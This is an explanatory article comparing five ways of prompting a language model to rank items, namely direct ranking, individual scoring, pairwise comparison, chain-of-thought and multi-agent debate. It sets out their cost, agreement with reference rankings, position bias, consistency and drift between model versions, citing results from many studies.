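# Five ways to ask a language model for a ranking: direct ranking, chain-of-thought, pairwise comparison, individual scoring and multi-agent debate

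## What are the five formats, and what makes a ranking good?

A large language model can act as a judge, ranking several candidate answers to a question by quality. Engineers use such judges to compare chatbots, sort search results, pick the best of several drafts and supply the training signal for other models. Scientists have begun to use them on papers and research ideas. The prompt can ask the judge for the whole order, a score for one item, or a choice between two items. It can also ask the judge to reason first, or show it other judges' answers. The same model may rank the same items differently depending on which format the prompt uses.

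Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and four answers to it:

- A: Air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches the eye from the whole sky.
- B: Air scatters blue light more than red.
- C: It has to do with sunlight.
- D: The sky is a mirror for the oceans, whose deep blue covers more than two thirds of the planet's surface.

Most careful readers would choose the order A, B, C, D. A explains the colour, B gives only the main fact, C is true but gives almost no information, and D is false. A reference ranking is an order that an experimenter treats as correct.

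### Five prompts for one job

| Format | A one-sentence prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | "Rank these four answers from best to worst and reply with their letters only." | An order, such as B A D C |
| Individual scoring | "Score this answer to the question from 1 to 10." | A number for one answer |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which of these two answers is better, or is it a tie?" | A winner, or a tie |
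| Chain-of-thought | "Explain the strengths and faults of these answers, then rank them." | Reasoning, then an order (or a number, or a winner) |
| Multi-agent debate | "Here are the other judges' rankings and reasons; give your updated ranking." | Revised answers from several judges, combined into one |

In direct ranking, the judge sees all the candidates at once and writes out their order. Papers usually call this listwise ranking, though the term can also cover picking only the best candidate. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a full ordering of the candidates, but with the listwise prompt in its appendix, the judge only has to give the number of the best answer. Picking one winner from a small group is less work than ordering the group, and search researchers call it setwise prompting. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević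 and colleagues, 2025) compares setwise prompting with the other formats.

Individual scoring, also called pointwise or absolute scoring, shows the judge one answer at a time. A program then sorts the answers by score. *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (2023) used a typical early prompt, which asked for a score from 1 to 5 and no explanation. Ties are common on such a short scale. One way to avoid them is to use the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each. Podolak and colleagues describe a similar version for search, in which the prompt asks whether a passage answers the query and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" determine the order.

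With the minimal pairwise prompt in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), a model compares two arguments and replies A, B or Tie to indicate which, if either, is stronger. Each reply covers only two items, so a program has to collect many replies. It can then rank the items by counting wins or by fitting a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength.

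Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, either because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models trained to do this, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Instructing such a judge to "reply with the letters only" keeps the explanation out of the final answer but doesn't necessarily remove the reasoning before it.

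Debate needs several judges. In the version that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, copies of one model first answer separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers with the instruction "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". This step can repeat. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows the same procedure and takes the most common final answer as the group's answer. That rule works better for questions with a single right answer than for rankings, because four items have 24 possible orders and three judges can easily give three different ones. The experimenter then needs another rule, such as averaging each item's position. A plain majority vote also uses several judges, but they never see one another's answers.

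Chain-of-thought and debate are additions to direct ranking, individual scoring or pairwise comparison, rather than alternatives to them. Wang and colleagues asked for a short explanation before the verdict in all three formats, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tested its pairwise task with and without chain-of-thought. Du and colleagues combined the two additions by running debates among agents that were already reasoning step by step.

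Suppose a study reports that debate beat pairwise comparison, but its debaters wrote out whole rankings while its single judge compared pairs. The gain might come from the debate, the switch to direct ranking, or both. A cleaner test uses the same format with and without debate. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), which describes a Google system that generates and ranks research ideas, reports such a test. The system's developers ran 2,000 matches, each between a correct idea and an incorrect one, with both a simple comparison prompt and a debate prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally accurate with both.

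### What twenty items cost

The number of calls to the model matters little when there are four answers to rank, but with twenty it differs widely between formats. Direct ranking takes one call, provided the items fit in the prompt, and individual scoring takes 20. Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n−1)/2 calls, which is 190 for 20 items, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In a debate, three models that each answer once and then revise twice produce nine judgments, compared with one from a single judge.

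| Format, 20 items | One judge | Three debaters, two revisions each |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 1 | 9 |
| Individual scoring | 20 | 180 |
| All pairs, one order | 190 | 1,710 |
| All pairs, both orders | 380 | 3,420 |

Papers differ in how they count rounds, so the factor of nine needs checking against each study. In Du and colleagues' worked examples, round 1 is the first independent answer, so a two-round debate among three agents involves six judgments.

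The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because calls vary in length. The single direct-ranking prompt contains all 20 items, while a full set of pairs includes each item 19 times, for a total of 380 items spread over short prompts. Chain-of-thought adds no calls but makes the outputs longer. Even thousands of calls can be cheap. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Six answers make 15 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 30 judgments per question, or 19,500 in total. They put the cost below $7 at the prices of a small commercial model.

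A sorting algorithm can rank items without comparing every pair, by skipping comparisons whose result would not change the order. Ranking 20 items still takes at least 62 two-way comparisons in the worst case, because there are more than 2^61 possible orders. *ListK* (2026) supports direct ranking by pointing out that one written-out order carries as much information as a long series of pairwise verdicts and uses far fewer tokens, though that information may be wrong.

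More calls also mean more chances of failure. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models (8 billion parameters or fewer) on sets of four answers. Individual scoring gave a usable result 79% of the time, the pick-the-best prompt 69% and pairwise comparison 65%. A pairwise result counted only if the program could parse every verdict and the verdicts produced a single winner. Larger judges probably fail less often, but a pipeline with hundreds of calls still needs a rule for replies it can't parse.

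### Accuracy: agreement with a reference

Accuracy here means agreement with a reference ranking, which comes from human ratings or known right answers. The usual measure is rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose the judge orders the sky answers B A D C, and the reference order is A B C D. The judge agrees with the reference on four of the six pairs (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D) and disagrees on two (A against B, C against D). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (4−2)/6, or 0.33.

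Spearman's rho uses the squared distance between each item's place in the ranking and its place in the reference, so one large displacement lowers the score more than several small ones. In B A D C every answer has moved by one place, and rho is 0.6. The order D A B C is worse by both measures because it moves the false answer from last place to first. Its tau is 0 and its rho is −0.2. Since B A D C has a tau of 0.33 but a rho of 0.6, a tau from one paper shouldn't be compared with a rho from another.

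Search research has its own measure, NDCG@10, which gives the most weight to the top of the list because that is the part search users care about most. Each of the first ten documents adds to the total according to its relevance, with less weight further down the list. Dividing that total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. A mistake at the top therefore lowers the score more than the same mistake near tenth place, and the order from eleventh place down has no effect. Scores can look low on hard material. *InsertRank* (Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal, 2025) used BRIGHT, a collection of search queries that take reasoning to answer. Keyword search averaged 0.265 on queries that GPT-4o had first expanded, and direct ranking by DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.372.

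Errors in the reference affect all of these numbers. Chen and colleagues examined 15 items for which four groups of people had labelled how one sentence relates to another. The proportions of each label matched exactly between groups in only 2.2% of comparisons, while the order of the labels matched in 43.3%. Rankings are therefore more stable across groups of annotators than exact proportions are, but they still differed in more than half of the comparisons.

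Their other finding comes from comparing formats with three small judges (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on several datasets. Where people had scored each option separately, asking the judge for scores tended to work better than ranking the options by the probabilities the judge gave them. Where the reference came from the shares of people choosing each label, scores did worst. Direct ranking held up reasonably well in both cases. A format seems to have an advantage when it resembles the way the human data was collected, and that advantage is little evidence that the format is better in general.

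### Four kinds of consistency

Checking accuracy takes a reference. Checking consistency only takes asking again, and there are four different ways to do that.

The simplest check of consistency is to repeat the same prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. About half of the pairs hardly ever flipped, but one reached 56%. Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The test was deliberately hard, because the answers in each pair were close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first from run to run, so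 the order may have caused some of the flips.

A model's rankings may reflect position bias, the tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined it as "a propensity to favor certain positions over others" and found it in every judge tested, mostly towards the first position. The test is to present the same items in a different order. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it is choosing by position.

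The direction and size of the bias depend on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries and counted the cases where the verdict failed to follow the text:

| Judge | Such cases | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |

Yagubyan reported that GPT-4o-mini had the opposite bias, choosing the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But one answer in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so a bias toward its own style could explain part of the result, which makes it less clear evidence of position bias than the swap test.

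A third check is whether the verdicts are consistent with each other. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as a failure when A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C. Feng and colleagues measure inconsistency as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. Out of 30 verdicts on six similar answers, an average of 4.1 would have to change for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

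Most of the intransitivity in these figures is position bias counted again, not circular preferences. The 30 verdicts include both orders of every pair, and a pair whose two orders conflict needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a quarter of the 15 pairs conflicted, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, the same calculation accounts for 6.5 of the 6.7.

The last check is whether a judge's results agree across formats. A judge is inconsistent if it scores answer A at 8 and answer B at 7, then picks B in a direct comparison. The strict definition in *TrustJudge* also counts equal scores followed by a declared winner, so a coarse scale will produce contradictions almost automatically because it produces many ties.

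All four checks keep the judge fixed, and the first three also keep the wording fixed. Changing either adds more variation. When Yagubyan rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always ranks longer answers first would pass all four checks, even though its tau on the sky question is 0. It would return D A B C on every run and in every presentation order, its pairwise verdicts would never form a cycle, and scores based on length would agree with those verdicts.

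Real judges show milder versions of this. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet LLaMA-3-8B agreed less with human ratings overall. The gap was widest in mathematics, where LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of just 0.03 with human ratings, against 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. On instruction following, LLaMA-3-8B agreed more with human ratings than Qwen2.5-7B did.

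Newer and far stronger models have the same problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to assess legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three judges ranked the tested set-ups in much the same order, but their correlation with the average of three human annotators was only 0.16 to 0.33. This is partly because the annotators themselves agreed little more than chance would predict (0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Even so, agreement among the judges doesn't show that they agree with people.

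Fixes can fail in the same way. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that neither better recommendations nor a more even spread of items across positions necessarily meant stable preferences. Repetition has a similar limit. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for a majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, but the 50-run verdict can still reflect the judge's bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

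Researchers disagree about how much a consistency check can tell us about accuracy. Feng and colleagues argue that contradictions set a minimum number of errors, so if at least four verdicts must change before any ranking is possible, at least four of them are wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that reliability and validity put no bound on each other. The two positions are closer than they look, because validity in the second paper is roughly whether a judge responds to the quality it is supposed to assess, and a noisy judge can do that on average while getting many single verdicts wrong. On either view, a judge can be consistent and still inaccurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also warns about relying on reference labels, because judging rules that were blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

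## How reliable is a ranking written out in one answer?

In a direct ranking, the program gives every item a short label, the judge writes the labels in order of quality, as in "[2] > [3] > [1]", and the program sorts the items to match. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) popularised this format for search results. It prompted the judge for labels only, so the answer contains no scores and doesn't show how close second place was to first.

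### Missing and repeated labels

A language model writes the labels one at a time, and ordinary text generation doesn't force it to use each label exactly once. Over 97 queries in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, GPT-3.5 repeated 14 labels, omitted 153 and refused to rank seven times. GPT-4 omitted only one label but refused 11 times. *RankVicuna* (2023) found the same difference between the two models. Short lists lead to fewer errors. In *ListT5* (2024), only 3 of GPT-3.5's 818 rankings of five passages were malformed.

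A simple repair keeps the first copy of a repeated label and adds missing labels at the end, in the order the prompt listed them. This always gives a complete ranking, but part of it may come from the prompt rather than the judge. Suppose the prompt lists the four sky answers as D, C, A, B and the judge writes only "A > B". The program returns A B D C, which puts the false answer above the vague one although the judge ranked neither. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) retried failed calls up to three times, then used a similar rule that assigned the last rank in the batch to any document still missing.

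Developers can also prevent these errors. Some model providers can force an answer to fit a fixed format, and Godfrey and colleagues saw almost no format errors with that feature on. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, let the model choose only among labels it had not used yet. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* skips the written list and sorts items by the probability the model gives to each label. These methods prevent format errors, but the ranking can still be poor.

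### Lists too long for one prompt

A search system may pass the judge 100 documents, more than ChatGPT could read at once in 2023. With a sliding window, the judge ranks such a list in overlapping pieces, starting from the bottom. For example, a judge that makes no mistakes could rank eight documents, numbered by their true rank (1 is the best), using windows of four that move up two places at a time.

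| Step | Places in the window | The judge's reordering | Whole list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5 4 8 2 7 3 1 6 |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | 7 3 1 6 becomes 1 3 6 7 | 5 4 8 2 1 3 6 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 8 2 1 3 becomes 1 2 3 8 | 5 4 1 2 3 8 6 7 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 5 4 1 2 becomes 1 2 4 5 | 1 2 4 5 3 8 6 7 |

Only two documents can move from one window to the next, so a single pass guarantees only the first two places. Document 3 got stuck in fifth place, and document 8, the worst, finished above 6 and 7. A second pass would finish sorting this list. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to their ranking software, gives the general rule that a full sort takes k/(M−N) passes for k documents, windows of M and steps of N, which comes to four passes in this example.

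The common settings are 100 documents, windows of 20 and steps of 10, so one pass takes nine calls. A judge that made no mistakes would put the best ten documents in the right order wherever they started, so NDCG@10 would not depend on the starting order. With GPT-3.5 on a set of 43 queries, however, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports an NDCG@10 of 0.658 when the pass started from the order of a keyword search and 0.252 when it started from a random order. Keyword search alone scored 0.506. The whole difference between the two starting orders must come from mistakes inside the windows, because a good document ranked too low in one window is left out of the later ones.

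Newer rankers still depend on the starting order, though a bad order seems to hurt them less. *ResRank* (2026), a system trained specifically for ranking, lost more than 6 points out of 100 on average when its input order was reversed. In practice, the first search stage usually supplies a decent starting order, which hides much of the problem.

The windows also have to run one after another, because each depends on the result of the one before. In the version of quicksort that Godfrey and colleagues built, the program picks some documents as reference points, called pivots, and includes them in every prompt with a different batch of the remaining documents, so these prompts can run at the same time. With the eight documents above, prompts of four, and documents 3 and 6 as pivots, the batches are 5 and 4, 8 and 2, and 7 and 1. The model places 2 and 1 above both pivots, 5 and 4 between them,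 and 8 and 7 below both. Documents in the same group tie and keep their starting order, so the result is 2 1 3 5 4 6 8 7. One more call on the first four documents moves 1 to the top.

The full-size version used ten pivots in prompts of 20 documents, then repeated the procedure on the top 50 documents and again on the top 20. It also averaged each pivot's rank over the batches, since a judge may order the same pivots differently depending on which other documents are in the prompt. Pairwise sorting applies the same idea to prompts of two documents.

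### Ranking the same list again

Rankings of short lists can also be unstable. In *Interestingness First Classifiers*, Sato (2025) had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rank the columns of each of two data tables by how interesting it would be to predict an outcome from that column alone. One table had five columns of sensor readings from an office, for predicting whether anyone was in the room. The other had seven features of research papers, for predicting which of two similar papers would collect more citations. Sato produced 20 rankings with each format and measured how well they agreed with one another.

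| List | Direct ranking, average Kendall's tau | Pairwise ranking, average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 0.615 (standard deviation 0.369) | 0.854 (0.128) |
| 7 features | 0.689 (0.344) | 0.766 (0.135) |

Five items make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.615 means that two direct rankings disagreed on about two of the ten pairs on average. Two rankings made by pairwise comparison disagreed on fewer than one. With seven items, which make 21 pairs, direct rankings disagreed on an average of 3.3 pairs and pairwise rankings on 2.5. The large standard deviations for direct ranking mean that some runs agreed closely and others hardly at all.

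Direct ranking can be inconsistent even when the whole list fits easily into one prompt, but lists this small can't show how the problem grows with length. Sato expects it to get worse as features are added, yet the direct rankings agreed slightly better on the longer list. The comparison with pairwise ranking is also uneven, because each pairwise ranking pools many verdicts while a direct ranking is a single answer, and pooling alone makes results steadier. It would be fairer to use the average of several direct rankings. Nobody knows the correct order of interestingness, so the test measures consistency, not accuracy.

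Averaging does reduce the instability caused by presentation order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* shuffled lists of 25 films or books 20 times and removed all other randomness. For Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, rankings of the same list agreed at a tau of 0.58 to 0.70, so two shuffles disagreed on roughly 15% to 21% of the pairs. Averaging the rankings from three shuffled passes raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80, but made little difference to accuracy. NDCG@5, the same measure for the top five, changed by at most 0.013.

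Ranking each list in two shuffled orders can show that a judge is sensitive to order, but it is a poor guide to which lists are unstable and need extra calls. Du tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on lists of 20 items. The rank correlation between disagreement on two shuffles and disagreement on four fresh ones was between −0.06 and 0.28. It rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four included the original two, but then both measures used some of the same rankings.

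For long lists, Do, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sampling*, propose a remedy they call self-sorting. The judge first writes eight separate rankings of its top choices. It then ranks those eight lists against one another, eight times over. Every time an item appears at position p in a list that came r-th, the item earns

(1/r)^λ × (1/p)^(1−λ)

points, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the rank of the list counts. With λ at 0.5, fourth place in the best list earns half a point, and so does first place in the fourth-best list. The items with the most points form the final ranking.

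Do and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 43 queries with 1,000 candidate passages each. A list chosen at random from the eight had an NDCG@10 of 0.421, and self-sorting reached 0.552. Picking the list that shared the most items with the other seven gave 0.513, so much of that gain needs no second round of judging. The researchers chose λ by its results on these same queries, which makes their method look slightly better than it is. On film recommendations with 100 candidates, where they set λ on separate data, a random list scored 0.370, self-sorting 0.423 and the list with the most overlap 0.403.

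The film test also indicates how much the eight lists differed. Someone who knew the right answers and always picked the best list would have scored 0.528, compared with 0.370 for a random pick. Sliding windows did not solve this problem. With Llama-3.3-70B, they scored 0.131 on the films, compared with 0.242 for a single random list, and took 56 hours, compared with 16 for self-sorting.

### Against a finer scoring scale

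Despite these faults, direct ranking had a reputation as the most accurate format for search, largely because early studies compared it with a weak form of individual scoring. They asked the model only whether a passage was relevant, yes or no. Sorting by the answers alone splits 100 documents into two large groups and keeps the old order within each. Some studies sorted by the probability of "yes" instead, which breaks the ties, but the model still could not call a document partly relevant. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, the yes-or-no method could not run on ChatGPT or GPT-4 because it needed probabilities that their interface did not supply.

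Godfrey and colleagues tested individual scoring more fairly. They wrote scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 points and described every point on each scale. The 11-point scale ran from irrelevant to a perfect match. GPT-4o then scored the top 100 keyword-search results for each query in ten public datasets. The table shows NDCG@10 for five of the datasets, and the last column shows the average over all ten.

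| Format | DL19 (web search) | Covid | SciFact | News | Touché (arguments) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, 2 points | 0.645 | 0.776 | 0.706 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.527 |
| Scoring, 3 points | 0.711 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.472 | 0.417 | 0.558 |
| Scoring, 5 points | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.400 | 0.568 |
| Scoring, 7 points | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.758 | 0.484 | 0.387 | 0.574 |
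| Scoring, 11 points | 0.737 | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.571 |
| Direct ranking, sliding window | 0.747 | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.585 |

Adding one middle option to the two-point scale closes more than half of the average gap to direct ranking, and the 11-point scale closes about three quarters of it. Using more than seven points brings no further gain. The Touché dataset shows the opposite pattern, possibly because a general prompt about relevance is poorly suited to finding good arguments.

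The main experiment compared the 11-point scale with both sliding windows and quicksort, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B as judges. Newer models have long since overtaken all four, and none of them wrote out any reasoning first. Either form of direct ranking beat the scale by a statistically significant margin in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. All nine were on SciFact, News or DBPedia (a set of searches for encyclopedia entries), so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of judge.

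Godfrey and colleagues then ran the comparison on two private datasets about US federal tax law, with 334 queries and relevance labels from experts. One dataset has labels for whole documents and the other for passages. Direct ranking beat individual scoring for every judge they tested on both datasets, and the lead was significant in every case except quicksort with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on whole documents.

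| Judge | Public average: scoring / window / quicksort | Private passages: scoring / window / quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.571 / 0.585 / 0.583 | 0.519 / 0.541 / 0.529 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.582 / 0.572 / 0.575 | 0.511 / 0.538 / 0.542 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.562 / 0.563 / 0.555 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.561 / 0.582 / 0.570 | 0.479 / 0.534 / 0.526 |

Sample size explains part of the contrast. Quicksort's lead of 0.010 with GPT-4o on the private passages is significant, while its lead of 0.017 on DL19, which has only 43 queries, is not. The lack of a significant win on a small public dataset is therefore weak evidence that the formats are equal. But sample size can't explain all of the contrast, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with scoring on the public sets and worse with it on the private ones, and the sliding window's lead with Llama more than doubled.

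Memorised test data could also be part of the explanation. A model that met the queries and their answers in training may do well in any format, which would shrink the difference between formats. *BIRCO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 could correctly answer 80% to 100% of the sampled queries in each of ten older search datasets without seeing any documents. But *BIRCO*'s own benchmark excludes queries that GPT-4 could answer unaided, and direct ranking and scoring from 0 to 10 still tied on it, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.634 each. This points against memorisation as the explanation. Expert tax questions may benefit more from side-by-side reading than most searches do, but nobody has tested that.

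### Scores from a shared prompt, and the bill

A ranking prompt can ask for scores as well as an order, and adding them hardly affects the order. With GPT-4o and sliding windows, it made a significant difference on only one of ten datasets, a drop of less than 0.01. The scores themselves were often worse than those from individual scoring. Godfrey and colleagues used two standard measures of how well scores separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. On each measure, direct ranking gave better scores than individual scoring in 10 of the 40 combinations. It gave worse scores in 15 combinations on one measure and 17 on the other. These counts favor direct ranking, because a loss counted only if both sliding windows and quicksort did worse.

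One of the two measures is the chance that a random relevant document scores above a random irrelevant one. By this measure, GPT-4o did worse with sliding windows than with individual scoring on the Covid data (0.812 against 0.888), but better on SciFact (0.980 against 0.924).

A likely reason for the losses is that a document's score depends on the other documents in the prompt. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read several documents together and score each one. Five of them were within 0.010 of each other in accuracy on NDCG@10. But when the researchers shuffled the documents and kept those above a fixed score, the sets kept from different shuffles overlapped by only 66% to 84%, depending on the model. This is a good reason to score documents one at a time when the task needs a cut-off and not just an order.

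Individual scoring was also cheaper here, although it made more calls. Godfrey and colleagues estimate that their direct rankings used about 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), because the judge rereads documents that appear in overlapping windows or as repeated pivots. An exact count gives a ratio of 2.8. Direct ranking takes nine windows for the full list, four for the top 50 and one for the top 20, which makes 14 prompts of 20 documents, or 280 document readings instead of 100. Both ratios leave out the instructions, which individual scoring has to repeat 100 times. Scoring is also faster, because all 100 calls can run at once, compared with nine at a time for quicksort and one for the sliding window.

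## What does a score given to one item tell you?

A ranking always has a first place, even when every item is bad. If a judge ranked only answers C and D to the sky question, the vague answer would come first, and the ranking would not show that neither is worth publishing. Individual scores can show this, because a program can compare each one with a threshold, such as 7 out of 10.

Individual scoring also takes only one call per item, and all the calls can run at once. Adding a twenty-first item takes one more call, while comparing it with every other item would take 20. Old scores remain usable when new items arrive, as long as a 7 still means what it did before.

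### How close scores come to expert marks

School exams are a good test of whether a score is at the right level, because a marking scheme sets out what each step is worth. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students had written to 14 mathematics problems, 16 per problem, and had experts mark them. Each model judge received the problem, a reference solution with the marking scheme, and one student's answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a mark. As a control, the researchers had various models write another 224 solutions to the same problems as if they were students, and the experts marked those too.

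| Judge | Same mark as the expert | Off by 2 marks or more | Mean squared error, students | Mean squared error, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 | 7.12 |

The first two columns of results are for the students' answers. Mean squared error averages the squares of the differences, so one mark that is 3 off counts as much as nine marks that are 1 off.

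An unclear marking scheme can't explain these errors. A second person marked 50 of the students' answers, gave the same mark as the first in 82% of cases and never differed by 2 or more marks. Three of the four judges had roughly half as much error on the model-written solutions as on the students' answers, so a test built only from model-written solutions would make them look much better than they are at marking people's work. The fourth judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked both poorly.

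Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least 2. In 26 of them, Gemini and the experts disagreed about how serious a mistake was. Gemini often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, while the experts followed the marking scheme. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Telling Gemini to verify the answer first raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%, and using a vote among several agents raised it to 31.2%. Even when shown two marked answers to the same problem, Gemini and Qwen matched the experts' scores exactly less than 40% of the time.

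None of this measures how well the judges would have ranked the students. A judge that gave every student 2 marks too many would never match the expert's marks, but it would put the students in the same order. It would also pass some students who should have failed.

### When the judge model changes

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit a newer version of it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The table gives the average shift in scores, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

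| Update | Average shift | Kendall's tau, old against new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Running the same version twice also changes the selection, so the update accounts for only part of each figure in the last column: 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma's small average shift is misleading because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. No single correction to the scores can undo both changes.

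Scores from commercial models also drift between versions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions' scores put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the selection boundary. Adjusting the scores using a small reference set cut this to 19%.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before switching to a new version of the judge, using a fixed set of sound and flawed items. If the new version gives more than half the items the same score, it shouldn't be used. If it changes their order more than rerunning either version would, everything needs rescoring. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, an adjustment is enough. The exact limits are provisional because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of their data.

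A fixed set also helps show whether average scores fell because the items got worse or because the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing the judge, using either a smaller model or a prompt that tells the judge to choose the lower score when it is unsure between two.

### Bunched scores and ties

After Mistral's update, version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead, the lists still separated flawed proposals from sound ones. The model could still tell the proposals apart, but its scores no longer showed the difference. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

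Milder bunching is common. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of 2,284 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. Many of the answers were probably good, so that figure alone proves little. But on an odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the same judge gave 58.5% of the same answers a 7.0, apparently because 7 is a round number. A score of 7.0 is 80% of the way up that scale, so it would miss a 90% threshold that a 5 out of 5 passes.

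Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped most where answers are clearly right or wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores more than 10 points (out of 100) away from their 0-to-5 equivalents fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended requests, it fell from 97.1% to 71.6%.

Scores cluster in different parts of the scale depending on the judge and the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 judges gave most mathematical solutions scores near 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used a wider range of scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. That would be a serious fault in medical screening, where the extreme scores matter most.

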